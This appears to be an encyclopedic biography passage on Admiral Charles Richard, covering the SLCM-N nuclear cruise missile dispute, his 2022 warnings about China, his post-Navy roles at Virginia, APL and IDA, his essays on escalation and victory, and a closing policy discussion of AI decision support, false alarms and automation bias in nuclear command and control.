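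Charles Glaser, James Acton and Steve Fetter argued in Foreign Affairs in 2023 that existing US forces can already deter both Russia and China. In their view, deterrence depends on being able to do unbearable damage after an attack, and American submarines can do that to both countries together. One Ohio-class submarine carries around 90 warheads, and several are at sea at any time. New Chinese silos do not change this, because the United States does not need to destroy them to retaliate.

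The disagreement is about what the weapons are for. Presidents of both parties have told the military to be able to strike an enemy's nuclear forces as well as retaliate, partly to limit the damage to the United States. Under those instructions each new silo is another target, and a bigger Chinese force requires either more American warheads or less ambitious plans. Glaser, Acton and Fetter would stop targeting silos. Richard took his instructions as given, as he had in the modernization debate. The case against targeting silos is strong for a large attack but weaker for the danger that worried Richard most in 2022, a small nuclear strike on a battlefield, because a president might not be willing to destroy cities in response.

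### The dispute over SLCM-N

SLCM-N is a nuclear-armed cruise missile that the Navy would launch from ships or submarines. The Obama administration retired the nuclear version of the Navy's Tomahawk cruise missile, and the Trump administration proposed SLCM-N as a replacement in 2018. President Biden proposed canceling SLCM-N in his March 2022 budget, in line with his Nuclear Posture Review.

On 4 April, Richard wrote to lawmakers that the war in Ukraine and China's buildup had convinced him that "a deterrence and assurance gap exists", according to C4ISRNET's *US Strategic Command chief*. "Assurance" means convincing allies that the United States would protect them. The law requires commanders to tell Congress about priorities that the budget leaves out, but Richard requested no money and did not name the missile. He said he was otherwise satisfied with the budget, and asked for another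 look at a weapon that would be low-yield (less powerful than most nuclear warheads) and non-ballistic (flying to its target like an aircraft instead of arcing through space). It should also not need "visible generation", such as loading bombers on a runway where satellites can see them.

That description fit SLCM-N. When Senator Tom Cotton asked Richard on 4 May whether he meant that missile, Richard said yes, according to Defense News' *US nuclear commander warns of deterrence ‘crisis’ against Russia and China* (2022). He insisted that he was not trying to reopen the review, whose strategy he praised. He said his recommendation came from what he had learned since the invasion.

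The idea is that Russia would be less tempted to fire a small nuclear weapon if it knew that the president had a similar one nearby. A submarine can wait close to a war for months without being found, and does not need an ally's airfield. General Tod Wolters, who commanded American forces in Europe, supported the missile. So did General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, who repeated his support on 5 April, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Joint chiefs chairman boosts SLCM-N again in House Armed Services hearing* (2022). But he told the House that no enemy should underestimate the American arsenal because of a decision about one missile.

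Secretary of Defense Lloyd Austin said at the same hearing that the missile would add too little to justify its cost. Representative Joe Courtney, whose subcommittee oversaw shipbuilding, objected that each nuclear missile would take space from conventional weapons on an attack submarine. Representative Adam Smith, the committee's chairman, agreed that the missile would complicate the submarines' work and pointed out that the Air Force was already developing a new nuclear cruise missile for bombers. Milley answered that the Navy had about 50 attack submarines and could limit the job to some of them.

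The Cipher Brief's *U.S. Strategy for Addressing the Nuclear Deterrence and Assurance Gap*, an opinion column, argued that the United States had already filled the gap. In 2019 the Navy had begun carrying the W76-2, a low-yield warhead for the Trident missile, which the Trump administration had justified by citing the same Russian threat. The Air Force had more than 100 adjustable-yield bombs at bases in Europe and hundreds of cruise missiles with low-yield settings. At the May hearing, Senator Angus King had asked whether the country lacked the kind of weapon Richard described, and Richard had replied, "That's correct." The column called this "not quite being honest."

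That is too harsh, because Richard's answer was literally true. The W76-2 is on a ballistic missile, and the Air Force's weapons need aircraft that an enemy can watch. But he had described the gap by listing the features of the missile he wanted, so he did not show that those features were worth paying for. The best argument for them is that a Trident launch would reveal the position of a submarine that is meant to stay hidden, and that Russia could not tell whether the missile carried one small warhead or several large ones. A nuclear cruise missile would cause a different confusion, because the Navy regularly fires conventional Tomahawks, and an enemy who knew that some of the Navy's cruise missiles were nuclear would have to wonder about every launch. Richard had complained about the same ambiguity in Russia's weapons.

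The timing was also awkward for Richard's argument, since he was citing an ongoing war to argue for a missile that would not be ready for more than a decade. Russia had not used a nuclear weapon in Ukraine by the time he retired, which suggests that existing forces were enough to deter it, at least in that case. But Putin may have had other reasons to hold back, including pressure from China and India and the doubtful military value of a nuclear strike.

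Congress sided with Richard and Milley. In December 2022 it authorized $25 million for the missile and $20 million for its warhead, small amounts that kept the work going. A year later it ordered the Pentagon to start a formal acquisition program and have the missile ready for service by September 2034. In the summer of 2025, after President Trump returned to office, Congress added $2 billion for the missile and $400 million for the warhead. The lawmaker who opened a hearing on the military's plans for fiscal 2026 called SLCM-N "a critical program", according to U.S. Strategic Command. In 2026 the missile is still in development and years from joining the fleet.

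### "The ship is slowly sinking"

On 2 November, five weeks before he left STRATCOM, Richard gave his most widely reported speech, at the Naval Submarine League's annual symposium in Arlington, Virginia. The Washington Times (2022) dated the speech to that Wednesday, and the Naval Warfare Studies Institute's *Naval Submarine League Annual Symposium* (2022) shows that the symposium ran only on 1 and 2 November. Some outlets gave the date as 3 November, probably because the Defense Department published its account then.

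On deterring China, Richard said "the ship is slowly sinking", according to the Defense Department's account, *Stratcom Commander Says US Should Look To 1950s To Regain Competitive Edge* (Lopez, 2022). He called the war in Ukraine "just the warmup" and said, "The big one is coming."

His evidence was that China was putting new weapons into service faster than the United States. If that continued, he said, good plans and good commanders would not make up for having too few forces. He thought submarines might be the only real advantage the United States had left, and that it could lose this too unless it fixed its maintenance problems and built boats faster. In August he had told the Huntsville audience that more than half of the Pentagon's major programs were late, some by five to ten years.

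China's faster buildup was evidence that the US lead was shrinking, but not that deterrence had already weakened, since the United States still had several times as many warheads. Richard sometimes made the gap in speed look greater than it was. In August he had said that China's 360 new silos could each hold a missile with up to ten warheads. That would total up to 3,600 warheads, though in March he had told the Senate to expect at least 1,000 by 2030.

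He looked to the 1950s for a remedy. Soviet air defenses were then becoming good enough to stop American bombers, so the Air Force asked for a missile that a B-52 could launch from a safe distance. Richard said the request was "almost written on a napkin" and that the result, the Hound Dog, reached bomber squadrons in 33 months. He wanted officials to ask what it would take to deliver the new submarine, bomber and cruise missile on time, rather than plan how to cope with delays. The answer might be money, people, legal authority or a willingness to accept more risk.

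The question is a good one, but the Hound Dog is a weaker example than Richard suggested. The Air Force issued the requirement in March 1956 and accepted the first production missile in December 1959, nearly four years later. Richard's figure is closer to the time from contract to delivery. He also said in August that the country had kept the missile for 33 years, but the Air Force took it off alert in 1975 and had retired the last one by 1978. Even so, four years is very fast by modern standards. The Air Force signed the first contracts for its new nuclear cruise missile in 2017 and expects to have it in service around 2030.

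The Hound Dog's builders also had advantages that a change of attitude would not restore. They reused technology from the Navaho, a larger cruise missile that the same company had worked on for a decade before the Air Force canceled it. The country was also spending a far larger share of its economy on defense, and Senator King noted at the May hearing that nuclear forces had taken 17% of the defense budget in 1962, compared with 6.4% in 2022. Other rushed weapons of the period failed, including the Skybolt, a ballistic missile meant to replace the Hound Dog on the B-52. It failed its first five flight tests, and President Kennedy canceled it in 1962.

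The War Zone's *Extremely Ominous Warning About China From US Strategic Command Chief* (2022) ranked the speech among the most dire remarks about China from any senior American official. It said that a wish for more money might partly explain the remarks, but that there was no clear sign this was the main reason. Hauptman (2022), in *US Strategic Command chief*, called such bluntness from the head of the nuclear forces "certainly unusual — and foreboding."

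Richard said it would not be very long before somebody tested the United States, but he never said outright that the test would be a war. Some coverage went further than he had, including The War Zone, which wrote that he was predicting a "very long" war with China. Four years later the United States and China have not fought a war, although "not very long" is too vague to prove wrong.

### Handover and honors

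General Anthony Cotton of the Air Force took command of STRATCOM on 9 December 2022. He had been running the Air Force's land-based missiles and bombers, and the Senate Armed Services Committee had questioned him about the new job in September.

Sources disagree about when Richard retired. Some give 9 December 2022, the day he handed over his last post, while Johns Hopkins APL, the research laboratory that later hired him, says he retired in 2023 after 41 years of service. Both can be right, because federal law makes most military retirements take effect on the first day of a month. His formal retirement therefore probably came on 1 January 2023 or soon after.

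The laboratory lists two Defense Distinguished Service Medals, the Pentagon's highest award for service outside combat, and one Navy Distinguished Service Medal. It also lists five Legion of Merit awards and a Defense Meritorious Service Medal. Published lists disagree only on the number of Defense Superior Service Medals, which honor senior officers for work in posts serving more than one branch of the military. Johns Hopkins lists one, but others list three. Richard held enough such posts to have earned three, but the number remains uncertain without the award citations.

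## University, laboratory and research institute, and his case for military AI, 2023 to 2026

Richard retired from the Navy in January 2023, according to the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA). He then spent three years as a professor and adviser before becoming IDA's president. In the fall of 2024 he published essays on escalation and victory, and an article urging the military to adopt artificial intelligence.

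### Professor, fellow and company adviser

In September 2023 the University of Virginia named Richard a James R. Schlesinger Distinguished Professor at its Miller Center, which studies the presidency and public policy. The university had created the post in 2007 to bring public servants to campus. Kelly (2023), in *Miller Center Names Two Schlesinger Professors*, reported that Richard would speak at events, work with students and faculty, and write for the center. He would also help the university's National Security Policy Center with research on the theory behind American deterrence. Richard had said in 2022 that the country's expertise in this field had declined. Kelly quoted him as saying that no other part of warfare was so "dependent upon academic input."

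Richard's October 2023 lecture on deterrence had room for 15 people, according to the National Security Policy Center's *Introduction to Modern Operational Strategic Deterrence* (2023). His appointment was for one academic year, but he was still using the title in October 2024.

In May 2024 Richard became a senior fellow at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), which has done research for the Navy since the Second World War. General David Berger, a former commandant of the Marine Corps, joined with him. According to APL, senior fellows advise the laboratory's technical staff, whose work informs the decisions of military leaders and officials.

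In June 2025 Richard joined the advisory board of Fuse, a California company that wants to generate power from nuclear fusion and also sells radiation testing. A nuclear explosion gives off radiation that can disable electronics far away. The United States stopped testing weapons underground in 1992, so engineers need machines that imitate the effect. In Fuse's announcement (2025), Richard said that all American military equipment had to be ready for a battlefield with "nuclear effects", and called the company's service "essential" for meeting that demand. He had been telling officers to prepare for nuclear use since 2020, but he was now speaking on behalf of a company that would profit if the Pentagon agreed.

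### President of the Institute for Defense Analyses

IDA's board chose Richard in October 2025 to succeed Norton Schwartz, a retired Air Force general who had led the institute for six years. IDA (2025) gave his starting date as 14 March 2026, and IDA (2026) confirmed in March that he had taken over. He directs more than 1,000 scientists, technologists and analysts.

The institute's three federally funded research centers do work that the government does not have enough experts to do itself. The Systems and Analyses Center studies weapons, their costs and their test results for the Pentagon. The Science and Technology Policy Institute supports the White House science office. The Center for Communications and Computing works on codes and advanced computing for the National Security Agency.

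Such centers can see secret plans and companies' confidential data. In return, federal rules require them to be independent and free of conflicts of interest. An earlier IDA president, Admiral Dennis Blair, resigned in 2006 after critics pointed out that he sat on the board of a supplier for the F-22 fighter while IDA was studying how the Pentagon should buy it. The Pentagon's inspector general found that Blair had broken IDA's conflict-of-interest rules but had not influenced the study. Richard's IDA biography does not mention Fuse, so it is unclear whether he still advises the company.

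His one public change so far came in May 2026, when the institute created the post of executive vice president for the Systems and Analyses Center and the Science and Technology Policy Institute and gave it to Bram Lillard. Chris Green, who already oversaw the Center for Communications and Computing, received the same rank. IDA (2026) said the aim was to meet demand from government sponsors and support Richard's oversight of the centers.

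### Escalation as a tool

Richard wrote both essays with Robert Peters of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. The National Institute for Public Policy, which generally favors stronger nuclear forces, published them three weeks apart.

In the first, *Escalation*, Richard and Peters (2024) complained that American officers and officials had come to use "escalatory" as another word for "bad". They defined escalation as making a conflict more violent or widening it, and pointed out that deterrence depends on the threat of doing so. If an opponent thinks the United States will avoid escalation no matter what, the threat stops working.

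They argued that an aggressor works out the likely American response before it attacks, and goes ahead only if it thinks it can bear that response. An expected response therefore won't stop it, so the United States has to do something that the aggressor did not expect and that makes it doubt it can win, which they called "wrong-footing". Economic sanctions that the aggressor had already allowed for would be too weak. A threat to answer a limited invasion with a nuclear attack on the aggressor's strategic forces would be too extreme to be believed.

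The essay's main evidence is two war games. In one, senior officers advised an American president after an enemy had used a few low-yield nuclear weapons against a friendly country that was not a treaty ally. They chose to keep fighting with conventional weapons. Two moves later, after 41 nuclear explosions, some of them on the territory of treaty allies, they decided that a nuclear response was needed but that America's nuclear-armed allies should carry it out. In the other game, mid-ranking officers decided against sending aircraft and troops to protect an ally because doing so might look escalatory, and when the enemy invaded, it was too late to send them.

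The second example is more convincing, because moving forces before a war is an ordinary way to deter one, and it takes weeks. The first shows that senior officers can badly misjudge a crisis, but it doesn't show what Russia or China would do, since Americans usually play the enemy in these games. Richard and Peters said they had seen the same caution in many other games, but did not say how many.

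They were less careful with their real examples. They criticized calls for restraint after an August 2024 attack in Iraq, wrongly saying that Iranian-backed groups had killed five American service members and two contractors. The attack wounded those seven people, which makes the restraint easier to defend.

The main objection is that nobody knows in advance how much escalation is enough. Richard and Peters conceded that a badly judged step could make a war worse, but they did not explain how to judge one. This is harder than they suggested, because the United States would have to surprise an opponent and also predict its reaction. The opponent may be using the same theory, in which case each side would keep escalating to prove that the other has miscalculated.

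This danger is greatest with nuclear weapons. Commander Daniel Post of the Naval War College had studied threats of limited nuclear use as a way to end a war. In a talk four months before the essay appeared, he called such strategies theoretically unsound and likely to increase the risk of escalation, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *"Escalate to De-escalate" and Limiting Nuclear War* (2024). In 2022, Richard himself had called Russian faith in limited nuclear strikes dangerous. He and Peters did not recommend that the United States fire first, and answering 41 nuclear explosions differs from starting a nuclear exchange. But they put sending fighters to an ally under the same heading as using nuclear weapons, and the case for sending fighters does little to support nuclear use.

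Some planners were also weighing escalation more carefully than the essay suggests. Two Army commands had asked RAND to study which American policies risked escalation and to build a tool for assessing them. RAND completed the research in July 2023.

### What counts as victory

In the second essay, *On Victory and the Search for a Status Quo Ante Bellum*, Richard and Peters (2024) argued that Americans plan to end wars by restoring the prewar situation, the "status quo ante bellum" of the title. They thought this was a mistake because the aggressor went to war finding that situation intolerable and, if it were restored, would wait for a better chance to try again. They argued that the United States should instead aim for a decisive military victory and then build a new order that removes the enemy's wish or ability to fight.

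Their examples include the Peace of Amiens, which interrupted Britain's wars with France for little more than a year from 1802, and the First World War, which left Germany resentful and still strong. They contrast these with the defeat of Germany and Japan in 1945, after which the victors gave both countries a new place in the world.

None of the enemies they describe as decisively beaten in battle had nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union did, but the Cold War ended without a battle between the superpowers, so it does not support their claim that victory in battle has to come first. They leave out the Korean War, which is a counterexample. It ended in 1953 near the line where it had started, and both sides remained hostile, but the armistice has lasted more than 70 years.

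The essay does not discuss nuclear weapons, although it names Russia and China as countries that want to overturn the existing order. Richard had warned in his 2021 Proceedings essay that fear of defeat might lead either country to use nuclear weapons, and an American attempt to win decisively could create that fear. Restoring the old borders may be unsatisfying, but it leaves a nuclear-armed government with something to lose by escalating. Richard and Peters allow for victories that end in accommodation with the loser, as in Europe in 1815, and a limited version of their goal might avoid the problem. They do not say how far the United States could safely go.

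### The case for using AI now

Long before he wrote about military automation, Richard had studied drones in the Strategic Studies Group and, in 2018, was briefed on using machine learning to interpret sonar. In 2024 he and Anshu Roy, a technology executive, argued that AI was "ready now" for everyday military work. Grant summarized their article in *Navy Admiral Pushes Pentagon To Use AI Tools Now* for the Lexington Institute, a think tank that receives money from defense companies.

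Grant does not give the article's title, but it is probably "AI Is Neither Panacea Nor Plague", which appeared in *Proceedings* in September 2024. Johns Hopkins APL's *Senior Fellows in the News* lists that article under Richard's name alone, but it is his only publication about AI listed there.

Richard and Roy wrote that national security planners were already using AI to combine early signs of a threat and warn leaders sooner. They also recommended it for "grey zone" operations, in which a country such as China puts pressure on others without starting a war. Software could search unusual data for signs that an opponent cannot hide. An army preparing to invade, for instance, has to move fuel and medical supplies even if it disguises its tanks. Grant also says AI could help with Pentagon budgets, but does not explain how.

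All of this is decision support, meaning software that gathers, sorts or analyzes information for the person who makes the decision. Richard and Roy accepted that AI is sometimes wrong. As safeguards, they wanted openness about the input data, humility about the results, and a rigorous process of human judgment. Grant's summary does not cover nuclear launch decisions, either as a use for AI or as something to forbid.

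Early warning is a good use for software that can read more reports and images than any staff of analysts, but wars are so rare that most of even an accurate program's alarms can be false. Suppose a program checks every week for Chinese preparations to attack Taiwan, never misses a real one, and gives a false alarm in only 1% of quiet weeks. Over ten years it will raise about five false alarms, so if China prepares to attack once in that time, about five alarms out of six will be wrong. Leaders can accept that if they respond to an alarm only by having analysts look again, but not if they respond by moving forces.

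Roy had a commercial interest in the argument, since he was urging the Pentagon to buy, without delay, the kind of product he sells. He founded and runs Rhombus Power, which describes its business as "predictive decision support" for American defense and intelligence (Rhombus Power, 2025). Just Security's *Anshu Roy* describes him as the architect of Guardian, an AI platform that several government agencies use. The Associated Press reported in 2024 that Rhombus Power had predicted Russia's full invasion of Ukraine four months ahead with 80% certainty. That is impressive, but hard to judge without knowing how often its software has predicted attacks that did not happen.

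Richard has no publicly known tie to Rhombus beyond the article. His support was still valuable to the company, since few people have more authority on military warning than a former head of STRATCOM.

### AI and the nuclear command system

In his 2020 interview with the Mitchell Institute, published by U.S. Strategic Command, Richard said that a modernized nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) system would keep high-frequency radio as a fairly cheap backup. This old technology can carry messages over long distances without satellites. He did not include AI in the plan he described there or in his interview with defense reporters in January 2021.

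Richard wanted to connect NC3 more closely to the Pentagon's other networks. The services were then planning Joint All-Domain Command and Control, a system that would link sensors and weapons across the military and use AI to help sort the data. Richard said NC3 should overlap heavily with it, but "not 100 percent", because a failure of nuclear command would be so serious that NC3 needed some equipment of its own. In January 2021 he told reporters that no country had ever kept its nuclear and conventional command systems entirely apart.

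His public comments on authority suggest that he would not let a machine order a launch. At Brookings in May 2021, he said any system had to make it "very clear to the military who has the authority" to give the order. In *Past-Commander of United States Strategic Command (STRATCOM)* (2023), an interview with the risk-management publication Starling Insights after he retired, he said he usually wanted subordinates to understand a commander's aims and act on their own initiative. But he thought senior leaders had to keep strict control of decisions when the technology was very complex or a mistake would have very serious consequences. A nuclear launch meets both conditions, though he did not mention AI in the interview.

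His successor, General Anthony Cotton, was more explicit. He said in October 2024 that AI would improve STRATCOM's decision-making but that "we must never allow artificial intelligence to make those decisions for us", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI ‘Will Enhance’ Nuclear Command and Control, Says STRATCOM Boss*. He wanted AI to speed up data collection and sharing, which could give leaders more time to think. He also asked for research into errors that spread from one AI model to another and into AI that influences nuclear decisions indirectly.

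Admiral Richard Correll replaced Cotton in December 2025, saying that STRATCOM now had to deter enemies in a "tech-saturated" world (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *New STRATCOM Boss Stresses Deterrence in 'Tech-Saturated' World*). His sense of urgency is closer to Charles Richard's than Cotton's was. In GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*, he predicted that the first country to make full and responsible use of AI would gain a "profound, possibly existential advantage." Correll wants AI to spot signs of change before human analysts can and to help run war games. Like Cotton, he said it would not replace people in key decisions.

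Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general who led the Pentagon's first large AI programs, thinks that keeping a human in charge of the launch is the easy part. President Biden and President Xi Jinping of China had already made a nonbinding agreement to do so in November 2024. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), Shanahan is more concerned about the information that reaches the human. An AI model might misread a satellite image, and other software might pass the mistake on as fact. By the time a warning reaches the president, nobody may remember that AI helped produce it. People under stress also tend to trust machines too much, a habit known as automation bias.

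Shanahan's warning also covered systems outside NC3, such as conventional sensors and the chatbots that staff use to write assessments. Richard favored overlap between networks, which gives such errors more ways to reach nuclear commanders. Shanahan wanted officials to disclose any use of generative AI in work that supports nuclear options, and to study how errors could spread while there is still time, before a crisis. He wrote that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into NC3 or formal nuclear decision-making. In the same article, he quotes Cotton's March 2025 testimony that STRATCOM would use AI "to enable and accelerate decision-making," which is hard to reconcile with that claim.

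He also judged the language models of 2025 too brittle and opaque for intelligence analysis that supports nuclear decisions. Models have improved a great deal since then, but automation bias remains a danger because people check a system less often when it is usually right.

Shanahan and Richard disagree more about how quickly to adopt AI than about its value. Shanahan accepts that better early warning could make nuclear war less likely, and an alert that arrives days sooner does give a president more time. But a false alarm could also do the most harm in early warning. Even with people making every decision, software that mistook a Chinese exercise for preparations to attack could lead American commanders to raise their readiness. China might see that as a threat and raise its own, which the software would then report as confirmation.

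The safeguards that Richard and Roy proposed would only partly help. Knowing which data went into a model does not show how the model weighed it, and careful judgment takes time that a crisis may not allow. Their advice to start now is sound for budgets and routine analysis, where staff can find and correct mistakes. For warnings that could change the readiness of nuclear forces, it is safer to follow Shanahan and test how errors spread before connecting the system.
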